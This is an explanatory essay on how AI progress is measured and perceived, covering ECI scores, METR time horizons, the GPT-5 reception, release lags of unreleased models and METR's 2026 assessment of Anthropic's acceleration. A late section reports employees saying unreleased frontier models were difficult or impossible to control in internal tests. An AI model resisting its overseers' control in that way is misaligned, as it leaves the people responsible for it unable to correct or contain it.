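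The leading companies' scores drew closer together in the autumn of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in joint first place at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The three companies were within three points of each other, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year, so any of them could take the lead with a modest release.

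Seventeen days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, note that this was higher than the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models predicted, but caution that it is only one data point. The five-point lead equals about four months of growth at the pace since 2024. If Fable 5.2 really is that far ahead, the top score could stay flat for several months without any slowdown in progress, as it did for longer after GPT-4. How long it stays flat will depend partly on OpenAI and Google, which were much closer behind in November 2026 than anyone was in March 2023.

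Epoch AI also began publishing the probability that one model is more capable than another that month, which should make small changes in the lead easier to judge. It gave Astra a 72% chance of being better than Opus 5.5, which it had tied with in October, and a 99% chance of being better than Fable 5.1. So one model can probably be better than another even when their rounded scores are tied, and a three-point lead can be close to certain. There are fewer data for the 2023 models, so a difference of the same size would be weaker evidence that one was better.

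## Frequent small releases: the reaction to GPT-5

Progress seems to have stopped when one model leads for a year, but it can also seem slow when a new leader appears every few weeks, because each step is small. If a company's methods improve by one ECI point a month and it releases a model every month instead of every year, each model gains one point over the last, which is less than the margin of error on a typical ECI score. Users still gain 12 points over the year, but a reviewer who compares each model with the previous month's best will report every month that little has changed.

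By 2025 the industry was much closer to monthly releases. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* remarks that progress on tests had felt slow for a while because companies released models so often and each step was smaller. This hurt GPT-5 more than any other model, because its name led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### The launch

OpenAI encouraged that expectation. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) it called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Sam Altman told journalists that using GPT‑5 felt "like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" and that the model was a significant step towards AGI, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025).

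GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, was a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, handled the hard ones. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and requests such as "think hard about this". This spared people a confusing menu in which 4o and o4-mini were quite different models, but it also meant that the name GPT-5 covered more than one level of ability. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out in a comment quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index when set to reason at length, and below OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 when set to minimal reasoning. People who did not pay to choose a model, or did not know that they could, might get either level of performance.

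GPT-5's router broke for several hours on launch day. Altman wrote the next day, in an update that Willison reproduces, that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. The forecaster Wildeford estimates in *GPT-5* that roughly 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users. Many people therefore probably formed their first impression of GPT-5 from its weaker parts.

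Willison notes that OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, o3 and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users were fond of GPT-4o, and within days more than 4,000 of them had signed a petition for its return. Altman agreed to bring it back the day after the launch, at first only for Plus subscribers. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the company also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The launch presentation was also criticised for its mislabelled charts and buggy demonstrations.

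### The verdicts

*New Scientist* ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". In the article, Alex Wilkins argued that on many benchmarks the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When the newsletter Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant, he named two on which GPT-4 or its successors had already come close to the maximum score.

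Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that GPT-5 was widely seen as an incremental improvement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the moment to the start of the AI winter of the 1980s. Most of the article concerned expectations, investment and the supply of data and chips. Its main evidence about ability came from Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton, which had found GPT-5 in the middle of the field across a range of tasks, though cheap and fast. The article quoted Altman as saying that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", but he had also said that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Both statements can be true if chatbots have little room to improve at casual conversation but a lot of room to improve at harder work.

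Newport made the most developed case in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, drawing mostly on events before GPT-5. He began with the scaling laws that OpenAI published in January 2020. GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved about as much as the laws suggested, which persuaded much of the industry that larger models would lead to AGI. But by the autumn of 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and still failed to pull clearly ahead of its rivals.

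The companies responded by putting more effort into post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and wrote that "no amount of tweaking" would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but thought the recent gains were narrow. He also distrusted the tests of reasoning, partly because researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity.

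Newport's forecast was milder than the title. He wrote that if the sceptics were right, AI tools would improve steadily but gradually, and programming and academia would change dramatically, but the job market as a whole might not. In an NPR interview on August 23, transcribed in WGLT's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he said language models were still too unreliable to run business software on their own. He thought this was good news for anyone worried about mass unemployment in the next five years, but said the more distant future was a different question.

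### Pretraining and the rest of AI

Newport had good evidence about pretraining. The slow growth that Epoch AI found among models without reasoning fits his account well.

GPT-5 adds little to that evidence, because OpenAI did not build it as a much larger model. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, Epoch AI thinks it was not a major scale-up over GPT-4.5. Wildeford estimated that OpenAI would not have enough chips for a model with ten times GPT-4.5's computation until the end of 2025, and he guessed from GPT-5's speed that it was built on something smaller than GPT-4.5. Altman's explanation, reported in the blogger Mowshowitz's (thezvi's) post *GPT-5*, was that OpenAI could have made another giant model, but it was short of chips and would have disappointed many of the people who wanted to use it, so it made a model that was cheaper to run. Newport acknowledged that GPT-5 was mostly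 a refinement of earlier models. A company's decision to stop making its models much larger is some evidence that the gains from size no longer justified the expense, but it doesn't show how good a larger model would have been.

The weaker part of his argument is the step from pretraining to AI in general. That step depends on post-training making only small adjustments, and he assumes this in his car metaphor without showing it. Wildeford instead compared AI to a rocket whose first stage had burned out while the later ones were still firing. The later stages were reinforcement learning, more time for models to work on each question, and better tools. Neither metaphor shows how much the newer methods can add. The measured rate of improvement is better evidence, and it did not fall when the companies changed methods.

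### Which model to compare GPT-5 with

GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured when it came out, at two hours and 17 minutes. Whether that was a large step depends on what it is compared with. All the figures in this table come from METR's original set of tasks:

| Earlier model | Released | Time horizon (50% success) | How many times longer GPT-5's was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 1.3 |
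| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 1.5 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 41 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 15 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | 25 |

According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the basic error in the coverage was that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old but remembered GPT-4 as an advance over much older technology. If OpenAI had released nothing between the two, GPT-5 would have appeared as a 25-fold improvement. OpenAI could also have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model. Obsolete suggests the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, and Wildeford suggests o1.

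Comparing one generation with the next is fairer. METR put GPT-3's time horizon at nine seconds and GPT-4's at about five minutes. Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though the rounded times give slightly different ratios. The later jump was somewhat smaller, as Wilkins had said of other measures.

GPT-5 also took less time than GPT-4. GPT-4 came 1,020 days after GPT-3 with a 36-fold gain in time horizon, which is a doubling about every 197 days. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4 with a 25-fold gain, which is a doubling about every 189 days. Obsolete concedes "a relative slowdown" on these figures but notes that the second gap was five months shorter. If OpenAI had waited as long for GPT-5 as it had for GPT-4, the same pace would have produced a gain of about 42 times, so the slowdown disappears once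 the gap is taken into account.

The two rates are too close, and the measurements too rough, to show that progress had sped up either. METR's range for GPT-5 was about one to four and a half hours, so the gain over GPT-4 could have been from about 11-fold to 50-fold, even if GPT-4's figure were exact. The later jump should also count for somewhat less, because it crossed the range of task lengths in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

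Epoch AI also compared the generations on benchmarks that were prominent in each period, and found dramatic gains both times. This comparison is of limited use because Epoch AI looked for tests on which the older model had struggled, and any real progress is likely to produce a large gain on such tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, is more informative. According to Obsolete, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

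A similar ratio doesn't mean people will feel a similar improvement. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, whereas GPT-4 was good enough for companies to build it into their products. A change from nearly useless to useful is more striking than one from useful to much more useful, and it happens only once. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so they measure little of the improvement somebody would notice when planning a party or editing a letter.

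Comparing only with the previous generation can also mislead, because an average over 29 months could hide a slowdown in the last six. A comparison with a recent model avoids this problem if it accounts for the time between releases. GPT-5's horizon was 46% longer than o3's after 113 days, which corresponds to a doubling about every 208 days. That is almost exactly METR's long-run average, though slower than the pace ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2025. Even the unimpressive gain over o3 is therefore consistent with continued growth at the historical rate.

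Some disappointment was justified. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, its scores were so high that some people thought reasoning models might improve extraordinarily fast during 2025. Wildeford argued that if this had been happening, GPT-5 should have been a leap. He had predicted from the existing trend that it would have a time horizon of 2.9 hours, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the result was a little below his central estimate. GPT-5 was therefore real evidence against the fastest scenarios, and several forecasters moved their dates later, but it was poor evidence that progress had fallen below its previous rate.

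### The reaction in Washington

On August 9, two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself." He said the market was in a "Goldilocks" state, with several companies competing closely and people still directing what AI did.

The AI safety advocate Dave Kasten, who did not think GPT-5 was a failure, was struck by how many people in Washington were asking "what is gonna happen now that GPT-5 is a failure". Many of them barely used AI. His account is one person's impression, but it suggests that many people believed GPT-5 had failed without knowing much of the evidence. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the White House, took a different view, writing that the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than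 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

It is much less clear whether any of this affected chip exports. Shortly after Sacks's post, Trump made a deal with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on selling the company's H20 chips to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, but the administration had blocked its sale earlier in the year. Heikkilä and colleagues presented the deal as part of a change in the prevailing view, and cited analysts who thought Washington no longer considered AGI a risk. One of them, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, said that the administration's wish to spread American AI abroad was "likely due to a different belief" about a sudden takeoff to AGI. McBride was inferring the officials' motives, and did not cite any official who had changed position because of GPT-5.

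GPT-5 probably didn't cause the government to allow H20 sales again. Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5 launched, that the government had promised to license them. The August deal settled the terms, including a 15% share of the revenue for the government. thezvi argues that the wider policy also predated GPT-5, since the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months and had already agreed to a large deal with the United Arab Emirates. In his view, GPT-5 was "the latest talking point" for people who had already made up their minds.

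The talking point may still have influenced policy. If officials believe that AI is levelling off, a colleague who wants to sell more chips can defend that policy more easily, while one who wants to prepare for much stronger systems will struggle to persuade them. These effects are plausible but hard to trace, and nobody has documented a specific decision that GPT-5's reception changed.

### The next six months

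The critics seemed to have a point for about fifteen weeks after GPT-5's launch, until larger gains came. In November, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, and called the improvement on trend.

In January 2026 METR switched to a bigger set of tasks, on which GPT-5 did better than before, with a time horizon of three hours and 34 minutes. A fair comparison with later models has to start from that figure:

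| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success | Time horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 24, 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
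| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 5, 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |

Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon at 50% success was only 11% longer than GPT-5's. Opus 4.5 increased it by another 35%, GPT-5.2 by 23% and Opus 4.6 by 82%. None of these steps doubled the time horizon, but together they made it 3.4 times as long in six months. The time horizon at 80% success more than doubled.

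Progress also looked different depending on which company one followed. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 at 50% success, so someone who used only OpenAI's models could have concluded in February that nothing had changed since December. On the same day, the time horizon of Anthropic's models was more than twice as long as it had been in November.

METR did not publish most of these estimates until February, so for most of the winter its chart was too incomplete to fully test the August claims that progress had stalled.

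The size of the final jump is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the choice of tasks alone can often shift a model's time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR had also corrected a mistake in its method on March 3, which lowered the 50% figures for recent models by up to 20%. It first published several of the other estimates before that correction, so differences of up to 20% in the table mean little.

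Opus 4.6's time horizon is especially hard to estimate because the model could do most of METR's longest tasks. The curve that METR fits to its results can therefore depend heavily on the shortest tasks. Failing a few very easy tasks flattens the curve, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better.

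Excluding the tasks METR has made public makes an even larger difference, cutting Opus 4.6's time horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at that kind of problem, and that the suite has too few tasks to average out such strengths.

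Seven hours and 11 minutes is still about twice GPT-5's time horizon, slightly more than the 1.8-fold increase that six months at METR's long-run pace would produce. Adjusting further for errors in the estimated task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about five hours and 20 minutes, or 1.5 times GPT-5's. On that most pessimistic estimate, growth in the six months after GPT-5's launch was somewhat slower than the long-run average, while on METR's main estimate it was about twice as fast as that average.

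## Work that has not been released

Newport's evidence about pretraining came partly from news reports in November 2024, nine months before GPT-5 was released. On November 9, The Information reported that OpenAI was disappointed with Orion, its next large model. Over the next few days, Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports about the wider industry. No outsider could test these models, but many readers took the reports to mean that AI as a whole was slowing down.

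### The reports of November 2024

Most of the evidence came from unnamed employees. Some OpenAI employees called Orion's gain "far smaller" than the previous generation's, according to Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* Orion was better at language but did not consistently beat its predecessor at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Bloomberg's sources said that Google's next Gemini was also falling short of expectations, and that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus was better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

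The Information's sources blamed a shortage of data. In a passage that the Marketing AI Institute reproduced, they said developers had already extracted most of what they could from websites, books and other public text.

What outsiders could observe seemed consistent with a slowdown. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) pointed out that Anthropic had promised a new Opus by the end of the year, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now declined to give a date. Google had not updated its largest model, Gemini Ultra, either. Gary Marcus told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." On November 26, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) said that evidence was mounting that the era of exponential growth in AI might be ending.

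Anthropic told Booth that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, and Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall." Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, suggested another explanation for the gloomy leaks. He had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and found their expectations extremely high. They had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then, so a model improving at the usual rate could disappoint them.

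### o3 and GPT-4.5

Twenty-four days after Sparks's article, on December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. The company had extended the reinforcement learning behind o1 instead of making pretraining much larger.

The best-known result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by François Chollet, the software developer who had said in 2018 that progress was at its slowest in five years. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's limit on computation and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were not public, and Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in ability.

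On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified it reached about 72%, up from 4.4% a year earlier, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* The day after these results were announced, *The New York Times*, *Wired*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg still had headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. The newsletter's author had made the same mistake in June 2024, when he wrote that AI had improved only marginally since GPT-4 and predicted that the next generation would disappoint.

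OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, 117 days after announcing it. The released model differed slightly from the one OpenAI had demonstrated, because OpenAI had tuned it for speed and everyday use. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI at its medium setting, and Epoch AI measured about 10% on an updated version of FrontierMath. OpenAI had used more computation for its December test, and it had also funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The announcement therefore made o3 look somewhat better than the model the public would receive. The released model was still a large advance, with more than twice o1's time horizon on METR's tasks.

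The November reports were right about Orion itself. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, and it scored below o1, which had come out twelve weeks earlier, on Epoch AI's scale. According to Booth, people inside OpenAI reportedly called the preview version of o1 "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that it was built on a model of about GPT-4's scale. GPT-4.5 was trained with more than ten times GPT-4's computation, yet it scored lower than o1, which probably started from a much smaller base and was trained to reason. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for each word of input as it did for GPT-4o, and within seven weeks of the release it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

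People who called a stall wrongly extended this finding about pretraining to AI in general. The information they needed was already public. OpenAI had released the preview of o1 in September, and the Reuters article was largely about the search for new methods of this kind. On November 10, the day after The Information's report, an OpenAI employee wrote on X that there were now "two dimensions of scaling", training and the time a model spends on an answer. The preview of o1 beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks but did worse on others, which gave readers some reason to doubt him but did not show that the field had run out of ways to improve.

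### How long models wait for release

The release lag is the time between a model's existence inside a company and its public release. Outsiders rarely learn when a model first existed, but in some cases they can find a date by which it must have. The table compares those dates with the first time the public could use a model of about the same level:

| Model | Earliest date | First public model of about the same level | Lag |
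|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: OpenAI finished training it | GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months |
| o3 | December 20, 2024: OpenAI announced its scores | o3, April 16, 2025 | at least 117 days |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | July 19, 2025: OpenAI announced its result | by November 27, 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 | up to 131 days after the announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026: Anthropic gave it to selected organisations | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | at least two months |
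| Claude Mythos 5.2 | September 23, 2026: METR recorded its observations | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | at least 47 days |

A few outsiders saw GPT-4 while OpenAI was still testing it. In September 2022 Bill Gates watched it answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a biology exam correctly. ChatGPT amazed the public that November with a weaker model than GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August.

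In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that GPT-5 would be out soon, but that OpenAI did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5 came out 19 days later. People who treated GPT-5 as the limit of what OpenAI could do had missed a public statement that the company had something better, at least in mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with a similar Olympiad result in November, so the ability was publicly available within about four months, though not in OpenAI's own version.

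Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. On the company's internal version of the ECI, the model was 5.8 points above the trend line of its earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released publicly soon afterwards, was only about one point above the line. Somebody who followed only Anthropic's public models would have seen an ordinary improvement that spring and then a large one in June. But METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, which launched on the same day as Fable 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR's comparison included an early version of Mythos Preview, which most people had never used.

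In the last case, METR (2026) had concluded by September 23 that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR still could not share that conclusion a month later, when Epoch AI's newsletter showed the three leading companies within three points of each other.

Most of these lags are minimums. GPT-4's lag is measured from the end of training, while the others are measured from the first date a company or tester recorded, when the model may already have existed for weeks or months. For example, a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks staff access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Because the starting points differ, the table doesn't show that companies now release models faster than they did in 2023.

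### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These dates show a delay before release, but not how fast the company improves its models in the meantime. The best evidence on that is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

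*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. For each model, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access. This put released and unreleased models, including one from October 2026, on the same timeline and removed the effect of the release lag.

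METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

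When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The 1.4 figure is more useful for claims about the whole field. It is still an acceleration, but a much smaller one than the headlines reported.

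The unreleased models raised the estimate only slightly, from about 1.7 times to 1.9, Mowshowitz writes. They mattered more for the shape of the trend, because the newer ones continued the steep rise after Mythos. This made it harder to believe that Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had been improving its models at about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and had approached twice the earlier rate only recently.

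METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping Anthropic's staff do research, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

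nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, later added a different explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025 and was about the same size. It could therefore be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This would also help explain why the acceleration is smaller across all developers, since OpenAI had already had its share.

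The timing fits nostalgebraist's theory well, and METR's own view of late 2025 is partly consistent with it. But the theory explains the later months less well if Anthropic kept speeding up during 2026, as dprkay suspects. METR may have had evidence that settles the matter, but if so, Anthropic redacted it.

According to Bot Mutiny, the published report lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

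### When companies choose to wait

On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

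OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

Mills's sources gave no figures, so it is unclear how large a lead they meant by "far more powerful." In the data from METR's assessment, dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models shared dates with models that Anthropic did release and differed from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. That suggests a small lead in those two cases, about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Later models may be further ahead. Mills also says that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a result whose importance is clear without a benchmark.

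When companies wait longer to release their models, AI progress can look stalled from outside. Suppose the best model inside the companies gains 14 ECI points a year and the companies release every model after two months. The public frontier is then about two points behind the internal one but rises just as fast. If the companies extend the wait to eight months, they release nothing better for the next six months, so an outsider would measure no progress even though the internal frontier gains seven points. After that, the public frontier rises at its old rate again, about nine points behind the internal one.

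The visible rate of progress depends on how fast the lag itself is changing:

visible rate = actual rate × (1 − months of lag added per month)

A constant lag does not change the rate of progress the public sees. If the lag grows by half a month every month, the public sees half the actual rate. If companies release nothing, the lag grows by a month every month and the visible rate is zero. When companies shorten the lag, the public sees faster progress than is taking place. The same lag also hides more progress if research has sped up, so at twice the pace, six months would hide 14 points.

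Delayed releases stop the best public models from improving only if all the leading companies wait at the same time. While Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the public still got better models. The debate that Mills describes matters more because it is happening at both companies, though Google and others could still release their own models.

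Some delays do slow progress itself. Anthropic told Mills that it had postponed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. A company that trains later will have a better model later, whether or not it releases it. If the companies followed the advice of the employees who want to stop training, public models would stop improving because progress had stopped. Outsiders could not easily tell from their own tests whether progress had slowed or companies were withholding better models, so they would have to rely on what the companies and their staff told them.

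Forecasters might also see a model's results without having access to the model. Mills reports that a company could give outsiders access only through products for science, mathematics or business, and keep the model itself internal. Outside testers would then have no new model to score, even as the company published discoveries that no public model could have made.

### How far to trust insiders

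Nearly everyone who can describe unreleased work has a stake in how people see it. In December 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced o3, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with their colleague Benedikt Ströbl, argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that outsiders should not defer to industry leaders. They argued that the leaders had a financial interest in optimism and a poor record as forecasters, most obviously on self-driving cars. They added that inside knowledge gave an advantage of a few months at most because several companies were close to the frontier, which is minor for a forecast three years ahead.

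The record since then supports the first point. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the industry by September. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, so he was right about the direction but badly wrong about the date, even for his own company.

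Insiders have also underestimated progress. Jérôme Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, said in 2019 that the field had in many ways already hit a wall. Bill Gates saw GPT-4 six months before the public did, and a year later he still expected its successor to be little better. The employees who were disappointed by Orion knew more about it than any reporter, but the conclusion the public drew from their accounts proved wrong within weeks.

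They can also have reasons to play down progress. Ilya Sutskever said in 2024 that the gains from larger models had levelled off. Booth points out that he had just started a company with much less computing power than its rivals. Such a company would benefit if size stopped mattering. Anthropic had a reason to report a low figure in 2026. Cotra explains that its safety policy requires the company to recognise "dramatic acceleration" once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

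Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less certain and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Nobody has shown that Anthropic understated the figure on purpose, and 1.97 is less than two. But anyone who had automatically discounted the company's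 claims as hype would have moved further from METR's estimate.

Claims about productivity deserve much less trust. When Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be bad at judging their effect. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

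By October 2026, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa warns that faster work does not necessarily mean faster model improvement, since ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping. Cotra nevertheless finds the figure surprisingly plausible. Anthropic's progress depends on better algorithms and more computation, so if computation grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms requires labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings her estimate of the required increase in labour to about ten times.

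This calculation makes 12 more plausible than it sounds, but can't confirm the figure. Cotra starts from METR's uncertain doubling and assumes that AI caused most of it. Giving computing power a different weight would change the answer considerably.

Reports of a specific result from an existing model, which don't require the speaker to predict anything, have a better record. OpenAI published the Olympiad model's proofs, so mathematicians could read them. o3's scores were harder to check and partly depended on extra computation, but the model existed and the released version was clearly better than o1. Bad news about a specific model can also be reliable, as the leaks about Orion were.

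METR is more independent than the companies, but it depends on them for access and told readers that it could lose some of that access by criticising the redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they were looking for.

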